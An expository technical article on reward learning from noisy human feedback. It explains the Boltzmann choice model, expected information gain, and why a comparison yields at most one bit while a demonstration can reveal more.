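# How much one demonstration, comparison or correction reveals about a reward function when people choose noisily

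## The noisy-rational model and how information about a reward is measured

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers from human behaviour what a person wants it to do. This is useful because nobody can state the objective precisely for most complex tasks. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to decide how to weigh distance to other cars against the speed limit, reaching the destination and every other relevant feature of driving. People who can't write out those trade-offs can still drive, say which of two drives was better, or take the wheel when the car does something wrong. All of these actions are evidence about the same reward function, a hidden rule that gives each possible behaviour a number for how good it is for the person.

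Answering takes a person's time, so it helps to know which kind of answer would reveal most about what they want if the learner could get only one more. The learner could ask for a demonstration, in which the person produces the behaviour themselves, a comparison, in which they pick the better of two behaviours, or a correction, in which they change something the learner proposed or was doing. An emergency stop is also informative, since people halt a machine for a reason. Ranking these answers requires a model of how people choose, including their mistakes, and a unit for measuring how much a choice reveals.

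### Rewards and noisy choices

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete piece of behaviour: a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's whole path across a room. Most of the theory describes a trajectory by a short list of features φ(ξ), for instance the number of steps the robot spends on a rug, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

r(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights θ are the reward parameters. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses as an illustration a small grid world with three weights, one for staying off a rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching a goal. The learner can compute the features of any trajectory, so only θ is unknown.

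People do not always pick the option with the highest reward, so the learner needs a model that leaves room for error. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which has a long history in psychology and economics. A person with reward parameters θ picks option c from a set of options C with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely and the choice carries no trace of θ. As β → ∞ the person always picks the best option. In between, better options are more likely but not certain: if two options differ by one point of reward, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and a choice between two nearly equal options is close to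 a coin flip.

Reward enters the formula only through the product of β and r. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is why researchers fix the scale of θ. For example, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) keep the length of the weight vector at or below 1 in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. A value of β is also hard to interpret without the units of reward. In most of the simulations in *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several feedback types, the simulated people answer comparisons with β = 5, where β multiplies reward per time step. If β multiplied total reward over a 32-step segment instead, the same behaviour would correspond to a β of about 0.16.

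Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming we know only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957, selects the most spread-out of them, because any other would assume something we don't know. That distribution is the Boltzmann rule. Each shortfall ε corresponds to one β. The shortfall equals that of a random chooser at β = 0 and approaches zero as β → ∞.

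In the 2020 paper, the three researchers call this person a satisficer, Herbert Simon's word for someone who settles for a good enough option, and treat the two ideas as equivalent. Milli later restated the conclusion more cautiously, as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person who is suboptimal by ε. The later version is better because Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, while the derivation constrains only the average reward.

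The maximum-entropy derivation produces a β for one reward function and one set of options. Using a single β for many candidate θ, or for several kinds of query, requires the further assumption that the person's β stays the same when the stakes and the options change. Establishing that assumption requires data on people, because a maximum-entropy argument can't do it.

### Every answer as a choice from a set

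The Boltzmann rule needs a set of options, and for most human feedback it is not obvious what the options were. Jeon and colleagues proposed describing each feedback type by a choice set, which contains the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is needed when the options are not themselves behaviours and so have no rewards of their own. For example, someone who tells a robot to avoid the rug has chosen one sentence out of those they might have said, and the function maps that sentence to all the paths that stay off the rug, which have rewards. Similarly, a correction such as a push on the robot's arm maps to a bent path, and an emergency stop maps to a path that ends early.

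For comparisons and demonstrations the mapping is trivial, because each option is already a trajectory. Set side by side, the two look like this:

| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | The two trajectories shown, ξ₁ and ξ₂ | Ξ, every trajectory the person could have produced |
| Answer | ξ₁ | ξ_D |
| Probability of that answer | exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))] | exp(β r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ)), summing over all ξ in Ξ |
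| What it implies as β → ∞ | r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂) | r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every ξ in Ξ |

The numerators have the same form, but the denominator for a comparison includes only one alternative to the chosen trajectory, while the denominator for a demonstration includes every alternative in Ξ. This larger set makes demonstrations appealing, but it is also their weak point, because the learner never observes Ξ. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about an unobserved choice set can make the inference worse. For example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be unable to produce most of the motions that the learner believes they turned down.

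The demonstration column also presumes that a person can select a whole trajectory in advance. In a world with chance in it they cannot, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out, because the next action depends on where the last one happened to lead. They therefore treat a demonstration as a string of smaller choices, one action at a time:

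P(ξ | θ) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)).

The product runs over the state–action pairs (s, a) in the trajectory, and each sum runs over the actions b available in that state. Q(s, a) is the long-run value, under θ, of taking action a in state s and then continuing from there. Ghosal and colleagues compute Q assuming that the person's later actions will also be noisy, whereas Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every later action will be optimal. So the same β can describe somewhat different people in two papers that both refer to "demonstrations". The underlying scheme is still used in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which builds its feedback models on choice sets, grounding functions and a Boltzmann rule over linear rewards.

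### Information in bits

Before a query, the learner holds a prior p(θ), a probability for each candidate set of reward parameters. After an answer a, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · p(θ).

Candidates under which the answer was likely gain probability and the rest lose it. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain candidate has none. The expected information gain of a query is the average fall in entropy that its answer brings about,

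I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | a)],

with the average taken over the answers the learner thinks it might get. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this in 1956 as a criterion for choosing experiments. It is the same quantity as the mutual information between parameters and data, as the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) sets out.

Computed this way the quantity is awkward, because it calls for a fresh posterior for every possible answer to every possible query. A rearrangement avoids the trouble. Bayes' rule says that p(θ | a) / p(θ) = P(a | θ) / P(a), where P(a) is the probability the learner gives to the answer before hearing it. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over θ and a together. The left side becomes the expected fall in entropy about θ. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the answer:

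I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about how the person will answer. E[H(answer | θ)] is the person's own noise, the randomness that would remain in the answer if the learner already knew θ. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) stressed in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that this form is easier to compute, because the set of answers is usually small even when the parameter space is vast, and the learner need not update its beliefs for each hypothetical answer. A comparison requires only a sum over two answers, but a demonstration has too many possible answers to list, so Ghosal and colleagues estimate the average from a small sample of simulated ones.

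The formula also implies that a good question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot unsure how fast it should reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range in half, but the person can hardly tell the two apart and answers almost at random. H(answer) and E[H(answer | θ)] are then both high, so their difference is close to zero.

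For example, a robot can go round a rug or across it. Going round is better by one point under candidate θ_A and worse by one point under θ_B. The learner gives each candidate a probability of one half and asks the person to compare the two paths. With β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the odds that the person picks the better path are 9 to 1.

- Before hearing the answer, the learner gives "round" a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so H(answer) = 1 bit.
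- Under either candidate the person picks one path with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The entropy of that split is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.
- The expected information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The original form gives the same figure. The prior has 1 bit of entropy, and either answer moves the learner to a 90–10 split, which has 0.469 bits, so entropy falls by 0.531 bits. If the person made no errors, the noise term would be zero and the question would yield the full bit, the maximum for any choice between two options.

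If the learner instead starts out 90% sure of θ_A, it expects the answer "round" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so H(answer) is 0.680 bits and the gain drops to 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The same question to the same person yields less information because the learner has less left to learn. If the person says "across", the learner's belief falls back to 50–50 and its entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. A single surprising answer can therefore leave the learner less certain, but the average gain over answers is never negative.

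All these figures are valid only if the learner's assumed β equals the person's true β. A wrong β distorts both the posterior and the estimated value of a question.

### Region removed and reward lost

An older measure than bits treats every answer as error-free. In the limit β → ∞, each answer becomes the inequalities in the last row of the table, and the reward parameters that satisfy all the inequalities so far form the feasible reward region. This measure rates a type of feedback by the share of the region it removes. With linear rewards, a comparison gives the inequality θ · (φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0, which cuts the space of weights along a plane and discards one side. In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, a comparison that favors a path around the rug over a path across it discards the weights that make the rug attractive. It doesn't constrain the weight on the goal, because both paths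 end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug makes several cuts at once, because the rejected alternatives include paths that miss the goal and paths that graze the rug. It therefore also discards weights that make the goal bad or dirt good.

The two measures agree when people make no errors and the prior is uniform over the region. An answer that leaves a fraction f of the region then provides log₂(1/f) bits, so halving the region gives one bit and cutting it to an eighth gives three. The measures differ when choices are noisy. A mistaken answer treated as an inequality permanently rules out the true θ, whereas in the worked example it only shifts the odds by a factor of nine, and later answers can shift them back.

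Researchers have also adapted the region measure to allow for noise, scoring a query by how much unnormalised probability its answer is expected to remove. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a query showing the person two copies of the same trajectory gets the highest possible score on this version. In the rug example with even odds, the sensible question and a query with identical trajectories both score one half, although the first has an information gain of 0.531 bits and the second has none. They argue that the measure had worked tolerably in practice only because the optimisation tended to get stuck on other, more informative queries before finding one with identical trajectories.

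Regret measures something else, the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Let ξ* be the best trajectory under the true θ and ξ̂ the best under the learned one. Then

regret = r(ξ*) − r(ξ̂),

with both trajectories scored by the true θ. To make tasks comparable, Ghosal and colleagues rescale it so that 0 means the learner does as well as if it had known θ and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. Regret is what the person actually suffers, and bits do not convert into it at any fixed rate.

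The rug example shows this. From even odds, the learner picks the wrong path half the time and loses half a point on average. After one answer, its average loss is a tenth of a point, so the answer's 0.531 bits reduce the expected loss by 0.4 points. When the learner starts out 90% sure of θ_A, its expected loss is a tenth of a point both before and after the question. The answer "round" confirms what the learner was going to do, and "across" only brings it to even odds. The question supplies 0.211 bits, but they don't reduce the expected loss by themselves. A second "across" would change the decision, so the bits are still useful to a learner that can keep asking.

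Some information about a reward never improves the learner's behaviour, however much of it the learner collects. Bajgar and colleagues describe a state in which one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is certainly worth 1. The learner is missing one bit of information about the reward but already knows which action to take. Comparing the uncertain action with an option known to be worth 6 would, at β = 2, recover almost half of that bit without changing the learner's behaviour in that state.

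Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe three ways a query can give information about a reward's parameters without helping the learner act better. Many parameter settings share the same best trajectory, so telling them apart is wasted effort. Some parameters matter only to a handful of trajectories, yet they count towards entropy like any others. The learner may also ask its questions in one environment, such as a simulator, and act in another where different parameters matter. They propose choosing queries that make the learned reward agree with the true one on what the designer cares about, such as the ranking of trajectories. In their experiments, this method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carry over to a new environment.

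In general, the gap between information and usefulness has no limit. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) construct a learner that wants to predict a function for inputs between 0 and 1 but measures it at points further and further from that range. Its information about the whole function grows to infinity, while its information about the part it needs shrinks to zero. The example relies on a model with infinitely many parameters. They note that parameters and predictions are tightly coupled in linear models. A learner with three or four reward weights should therefore have a milder form of the problem.

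Researchers still use bits about θ, partly because regret is harder to compute. Computing regret requires knowing the task and finding the best behaviour for each candidate θ. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner often does not know in advance what it will have to do with its knowledge. Information gain also does well against other criteria that are easy to compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares three ways of choosing comparisons for neural-network rewards, and information gain did best overall, although the methods were scored on how well the learned reward predicted further preferences, not on regret.

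Bajgar and colleagues tested the difference in random grid worlds where the learner could ask what a noisy expert would do in a given state. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting points, they chose queries to reduce the regret of the learner's current plan, weighting each state by how much the plan would visit it. These queries brought regret to zero by the fiftieth query, while queries chosen for information about the reward reduced it more slowly. Without the weighting, the regret-based queries did about as well as the reward-based ones, so the advantage came from ignoring places the learner would seldom go. On an 8 × 8 grid where the learner might start anywhere, nearly everything it could find out was useful, and both kinds of query did equally well on regret and on knowledge of the reward.

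## Why a comparison yields at most one bit, and usually less

A comparison has two possible answers, and this alone limits how much a learner can expect to gain from one. The limit follows from the formula for expected information gain:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

The entropy of a choice from a list is never negative, so the second term can only lower the total, and I is at most H(answer). If the learner gives one of the two answers probability p, then H(answer) is the binary entropy

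h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy of p is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, one bit, at p = ½. A comparison therefore yields at most one bit on average. This limit doesn't depend on how the person chooses or what form the reward takes, so it is the same for a reward with three feature weights as for one represented by a neural network with millions of parameters.

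The one-bit limit assumes that the learner uses only the answer, but hesitation is also evidence. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and gaze can add information that the choice lacks.

### More than two answers

With K options, the limit becomes log₂ K bits. H(answer) is the average of log₂(1/P(a)) over the answers a. Because the logarithm is concave, H(answer) can't exceed the log of the average of 1/P(a), and that average is Σ P(a) · 1/P(a) = K. Four options can therefore yield at most two bits, and eight at most three. Doubling the list adds one bit to the limit but also doubles the number of trajectories the person has to look at. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) uses this limit to show that sorting n items by asking for the best of m at a time takes on the order of n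 log_m n questions, so groups of four need roughly half as many questions as pairs.

Some researchers let the person answer "about equal" as well, which raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, the person picks ξ₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(ξ₂) − r(ξ₁))),

and likewise for ξ₂, and says "about equal" the rest of the time. The number δ is the smallest difference in reward that the person notices. A learner gets close to 1.58 bits only if about a third of its belief lies on reward parameters that make the two trajectories equally good. If it has narrowed θ down to two candidates that disagree about which trajectory is better, it is missing at most one bit, and no answer can supply more than that.

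The third answer still helps in that case, because it gives the person an alternative to guessing. With δ = 1, the value in their experiments, and a reward gap of 2, wrong answers fall from 12% to 5% and the expected gain rises from 0.47 to 0.52 bits. People use such an option when they have it. Xing analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two language models, and 31% were ties.

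### The limit applies to the average

A single answer can be worth much more than one bit. Suppose the learner has twenty equally likely candidates for θ, and crossing the rug is better than going round it under only one of them. If the person makes no errors, the learner expects to hear "across" 5% of the time. That answer would leave one candidate out of twenty, a gain of log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. The answer "round" would leave nineteen, a gain of 0.07 bits. The expected value of the question is

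0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.29 bits.

The large gain is rare enough that the question is worth less than a third of what an even split would give.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, attributes some of the confusion in this area to using the word "information" for two different quantities. The information in an experiment is an average over all possible outcomes, and it is the quantity to use when choosing what to ask. The information in an observation can be calculated only after the answer arrives, and Ginebra recommends using it to check the model.

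The rug question shows why such a check is useful. If the person picks the worse path one time in ten, most "across" answers will be mistakes. Such an answer raises the probability of the odd candidate from 5% to only 32%, so it provides 0.53 bits instead of 4.3, and the expected information from the question falls from 0.29 to 0.12 bits. A learner that wrongly assumed error-free answers would have ruled out the other nineteen candidates.

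*Optimal experimental design* describes two ways to score a single answer. One is the fall in entropy, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer moved the learner's beliefs in either direction. The two scores agree when the learner starts with equally likely candidates, as here. But when the learner that was 90% sure of θ_A got the answer "across", entropy rose by 0.53 bits while the divergence was 0.74 bits, because the answer showed that the learner had been too confident. Averaged over both answers, both scores are 0.211 bits.

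### What noise costs

Take two equally likely candidates. Under θ_A the first option is better by Δ, and under θ_B the second is better by the same amount. A noisy-rational person picks the better one with probability σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

As in the rug example with even odds, H(answer) is one bit. The person's own noise is h(σ(βΔ)) under either candidate, so

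I = 1 − h(σ(βΔ)).

| βΔ | Chance of picking the better option | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 |

Someone who is right 73% of the time provides only about a sixth of a bit with each answer.

For small gaps, a comparison yields about 0.18 × (βΔ)² bits, so halving β cuts the information to about a quarter. Xing proves that the information still shrinks with the square of β even if the person also leans towards one option for reasons unrelated to reward, such as the order of presentation.

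Repeating a question recovers the lost information slowly. Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to identify the better of two options at a given error rate. For a 5% error rate, the bound is 4 answers at βΔ = 1, 14 at 0.5 and 325 at 0.1. This assumes that the person's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because people remember their earlier answers.

### An even split and an easy choice

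A comparison yields nearly one bit only if the options split the learner's belief evenly and the choice would be easy for the person under nearly every θ the learner still considers plausible. When the split is exactly even, the expected gain is the average of 1 − h(σ(βΔ)) over those θ, where Δ is the reward gap under each θ.

The even split is the easier condition to meet. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) model a person's preferences as a point in space, which each comparison cuts in two along a plane. Finding the plane that splits the learner's belief exactly in half takes some computation, but they show that a plane through the average of that belief is nearly as good. As noise becomes negligible, such a cut yields at least about 0.95 bits.

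Keeping the choice easy becomes harder as learning goes on. Early on, the learner is considering very different rewards, and it can find pairs of trajectories that are far apart in value whichever reward is true. Once it has narrowed the weights down, the remaining candidates all rank such pairs the same way. They differ only on pairs that are nearly equal in value, which people answer almost at random. In the analysis by Canal and colleagues, the guaranteed gain from an evenly split question depends on the product of the person's reliability and the spread of the remaining belief, so it falls as the belief narrows.

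A large gap in reward doesn't guarantee an easy choice either. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent reply is subtly misleading. Xing gives each question its own β, which measures how well the person can detect the difference. When β is zero and nothing else favours one option, the person is equally likely to choose either, so the answer has a full bit of entropy but provides no information about the reward.

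A learner that assumes one β for every question will overrate questions with hidden differences when choosing what to ask, and it will treat an even split of answers as a sign that the options are equally good. More answers to the same question can't correct this, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and Δ. I find this the most worrying way a comparison can fall short of one bit, since the learner can't detect it from the answers.

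### Why volume removal rewards useless questions

A learner that looks only for an even split can end up asking questions that teach it nothing. Volume removal, the older rule that scores a question by how much unnormalised probability its answer should remove, has this flaw. An answer a multiplies the learner's probability for each θ by P(a | θ). Without rescaling, the total that remains is P(a), so the answer removes 1 − P(a). The average over answers is

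Σ P(a) · (1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)².

With K options, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/K, which a question reaches when the learner considers every answer equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with K identical trajectories reaches this score by showing that the person picks each copy with probability 1/K whatever θ is.

The score depends only on P(a), the learner's forecast of the answer. Like H(answer), it measures how unpredictable the answer is, but unlike information gain, it has no second term that subtracts the person's noise. When the K options are identical, both entropies in information gain equal log₂ K, so the gain is zero, its lowest possible value. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes the same failure of the score for trajectories that are similar but not identical.

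Letting people answer "about equal" removes the exact failure, because people shown two copies of a trajectory will often choose that answer, so the three answers are no longer equally likely. In simulations on four robotics and driving tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that this option improved volume removal considerably, but information gain still learned faster on all four. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions chosen by information gain, especially the early ones, and real users rated its questions as easier.

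Lindley intended information gain for experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision. A later shortcut, maximum entropy sampling, keeps only H(answer) and picks the experiment with the least predictable result. This is harmless when every measurement is equally noisy, because the term it drops is then constant. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out that it fails for yes-or-no answers, whose noise depends on the question, and that learners using it keep asking about the noisiest cases. In their tests, it did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points. It matched information gain on many real data sets, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise. They also extended information gain to comparisons by treating each pair of options as a single item to classify.

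### The minimum number of comparisons

The one-bit limit also gives a minimum number of questions. Suppose the true reward is one of M equally likely candidates. The learner starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty, and each answer removes at most one bit on average, so identifying the true reward takes at least log₂ M comparisons, which is ten for 1,024 candidates. Counting gives the same result, because n answers can form only 2ⁿ different sequences and each sequence can identify only one candidate. The minimum still applies if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

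With noise the learner can never be certain, so the bound has to allow for some probability of error e. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that a learner with that error rate has on average at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) bits of uncertainty left. If no available question has a reward gap above Δ, each answer yields at most 1 − h(σ(βΔ)) bits, and so

n ≥ [log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)] / [1 − h(σ(βΔ))].

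For 1,024 candidates and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 11 comparisons when βΔ is 4, 20 when it is 2, 58 when it is 1 and 211 when it is 0.5. Xing proves a related bound for questions that differ in how noisy they are, and concludes that total information matters more than the number of answers. A few questions that people can judge well may therefore be more useful than many that they judge poorly.

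Real learners usually need more questions than the minimum, because the available trajectories may not allow an even split. With the twenty candidates from earlier and no noise, a learner that can always divide them as evenly as possible needs 4.4 questions on average. If each question can only separate one candidate from the rest, it needs about 10.5. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) studies a geometric version of this problem, where a person ranks n items by their distance from an ideal point. When the items lie along a line, binary search reaches the minimum, which grows with the logarithm of n. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements may require at least n − 1 comparisons.

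Choosing pairs at random also increases the number of comparisons needed. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, so ranking them takes at least 22 comparisons at one bit each. For K options, this one-bit limit gives a minimum that grows as K log K. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the same limit and finds that, with randomly drawn pairs, the number needed grows at least as fast as K² log K.

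Feature weights are continuous, so no finite number of answers identifies them exactly. Canal and colleagues prove that after i comparisons in d dimensions the mean squared error is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

Under this bound, halving the typical error therefore requires at least d more answers. With three weights, reducing the error a thousandfold requires at least about thirty more answers. The bound ignores noise. The paper suggests that a tighter bound would include it, since the guarantee for its own method gets worse as answers become less reliable.

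Bıyık and colleagues argue for collecting demonstrations on the grounds that a comparison can provide "at most 1 bit of information", which they say makes it "much less informative than a demonstration". But the one-bit limit doesn't guarantee that a demonstration yields more than a comparison, and people make mistakes in demonstrations too. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy enough, so the argument depends on how many bits a noisy demonstration provides.

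## How much a demonstration can reveal

A demonstration can provide more than one bit because the person chooses one trajectory over all the others they could have produced. If they make no errors, each rejected trajectory rules out the weights that would rank it above the chosen one, just as a comparison between the two would. A demonstration with a million alternatives therefore gives the same constraints as a million comparisons.

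Most of those cuts are redundant. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of six cells, where white cells have one unknown weight and a grey cell has another. An optimal path that avoids the grey cell shows that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, but the two weights could still be equal. Another optimal path, starting in the top right corner, reveals everything that the person's behaviour in the whole grid could. In random grids of 81 cells with eight features, a learner taught with an average of 17 well-chosen state–action pairs chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of states.

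### The ceilings

The formula for expected information gain puts two limits on a demonstration:

I ≤ H(θ) and I ≤ H(answer) ≤ log₂ |Ξ|,

where |Ξ| is the number of trajectories the person could have produced. The limit H(θ) applies because no answer can remove more uncertainty than the learner has. The limit log₂ |Ξ| is the same log₂ K that applies to a choice among K options, but K is now enormous. With four actions per step and ten steps, a person can produce about a million different trajectories, which puts the limit at 20 bits. If the learner has only 1,024 equally likely candidates for θ, it can gain at most 10.

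A more useful figure comes from letting β grow. As β → ∞, the person always produces the best trajectory ξ*. If each θ has a single best trajectory, the person's noise H(answer | θ) falls to zero and the gain becomes

I = H(ξ*),

the learner's uncertainty about which trajectory is best. In effect, the candidates for θ fall into groups that share a best trajectory, and a perfect demonstration identifies the group. It can't separate the candidates within a group, however often the person repeats it from the same starting point. If several trajectories tie for best, the person picks among them at random, and the average log₂ of the number of tied trajectories has to come off the total.

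H(ξ*) is usually far below log₂ |Ξ|, because most trajectories are not optimal under any θ. With linear rewards, for instance, a trajectory whose features are an average of two others' can tie with them but never have a higher reward than both.

### Eight routes

Suppose there are eight routes to a destination and eight equally likely candidates for θ. Under each candidate, a different route is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0. The learner starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about θ and considers each route equally likely to be demonstrated, so H(answer) is also 3 bits. A noisy-rational person takes the route worth 1 with probability e^β / (e^β + 7) and each of the others with probability 1 / (e^β + 7).

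At β = 4, the person chooses the right route 89% of the time. Their noise adds 0.83 bits of uncertainty, 0.51 about whether they will make a mistake and 0.32 about which of the seven wrong routes they would take if they did. The demonstration therefore yields 3 − 0.83 = 2.17 bits.

If the learner instead asks for a comparison of two routes, the right route is one of them only a quarter of the time. Otherwise both are worth 0 and the person flips a coin. The expected gain is

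I = ¼ × [1 − h(σ(β))],

which never exceeds a quarter of a bit. Even an error-free answer only rules out the losing route and raises the probability of the winner from one eighth to one quarter.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the right route | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from a comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 74% | 1.45 | 0.18 |
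| 4 | 89% | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 98% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| → ∞ | 100% | 3.00 | 0.25 |

A perfect demonstration gives twelve times as much information as a perfect comparison here, but this ratio depends heavily on the choice of rewards. If the learner could ask whether the right route was among the first four, an error-free answer would give a full bit, and three such questions would match the demonstration, but the learner can't ask this by comparing two routes. The demonstration's value also depends largely on how well the person demonstrates, and at β = 1 it yields less than an eighth of a bit.

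### Why later steps often add little

A long demonstration contains many actions, and the chain rule of information theory divides the total gain among them:

I(θ; ξ) = Σ I(θ; aₜ | everything up to state sₜ).

Each term is the information that the action at step t adds for a learner that has already seen the earlier steps. State transitions add nothing, because the probability that an action leads to a particular state doesn't depend on what the person wants. These probabilities therefore cancel, and Bajgar and colleagues leave them out of their calculation. Each term is between zero and log₂ of the number of available actions.

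Suppose the person in the eight-route example picks one of eight doors and then walks down a corridor for fifty steps. If people make no errors, the choice of door provides all 3 bits and the fifty steps provide none. If the routes instead branch at three forks, each fork provides one bit. The total is 3 bits either way, so the length of a demonstration is a poor guide to how much it reveals.

When people choose noisily, later steps in a demonstration help by confirming earlier ones, but they add little once the earlier steps have mostly settled the question. Suppose a robot's path passes three rugs, each presenting the same choice as the earlier rug example with β = ln 9. From even odds, the person's choice at the first rug provides 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. If the path instead passed three obstacles governed by unrelated weights, each choice would provide 0.53 bits.

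Bajgar and colleagues point out that a trajectory is at least as informative as the person's action in any single state along it. This is a weak guarantee, because actions in some states reveal nothing. One of their test worlds has a "jail", which the person can't leave and where all actions are equally good, so the person's actions there are random and as hard to predict as possible. In 2023, Sehee Kweon and colleagues proposed requesting demonstrations from the states where the person's actions are hardest to predict. In the test world, this rule selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations revealed nothing useful. Volume removal fails in the same way with identical trajectories. Choosing the starting point by information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all sixteen runs.

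### When a perfect demonstration reveals nothing

If one trajectory is best under every candidate for θ, then H(ξ*) is zero. The learner already knows what someone who chooses perfectly will do, so watching them provides no information. Someone who chooses noisily may still reveal something, because their mistakes can depend on what they want.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved two results about how much a learner would find out about θ if it could see a person's entire policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The first is that in some worlds an optimal policy reveals nothing about θ, while another way of choosing a policy reveals the maximum, log₂ |Θ| bits, where |Θ| is the number of candidate values of θ. In their example, one action always gives a reward of θ, which is positive, and every other action gives zero. An optimal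 person always takes the rewarded action, whatever the value of θ. A person who used a different policy for each value of θ would reveal θ completely. *Human irrationality* describes this kind of irrationality as contrived, since it amounts to signalling.

The paper's second proposition replaces the code with ordinary Boltzmann noise. In a world with one state and two actions, one action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to |Θ|, and the other gives no reward. An optimal person again always takes the rewarded action. A noisy-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. Someone who knew that probability exactly could work out θ, so the policy carries log₂ |Θ| bits of information about θ.

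In that world the learner doesn't need θ, because it should take the action that gives reward whatever θ is. Chan and colleagues address this with a further construction in which the learner must act under new rules about where each action leads, so that the better action depends on θ. The optimal person's behaviour under the old rules still reveals nothing about θ, but the noisy person's policy reveals everything the learner needs.

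A harder problem is that the candidates in the second proposition differ only in scale, and no choice can separate scale from β. So even a learner that sees the entire policy can identify θ only if it already knows β.

### The whole policy and one sample from it

A learner observes only a demonstration, which is one sample from the person's policy. A sample can't carry more information about θ than the policy that produced it, and it often carries far less. In the eight-route example, the most likely route is different for each θ, so the policy of a person with β = 1 reveals all 3 bits, but one demonstration from that person yields 0.12 bits.

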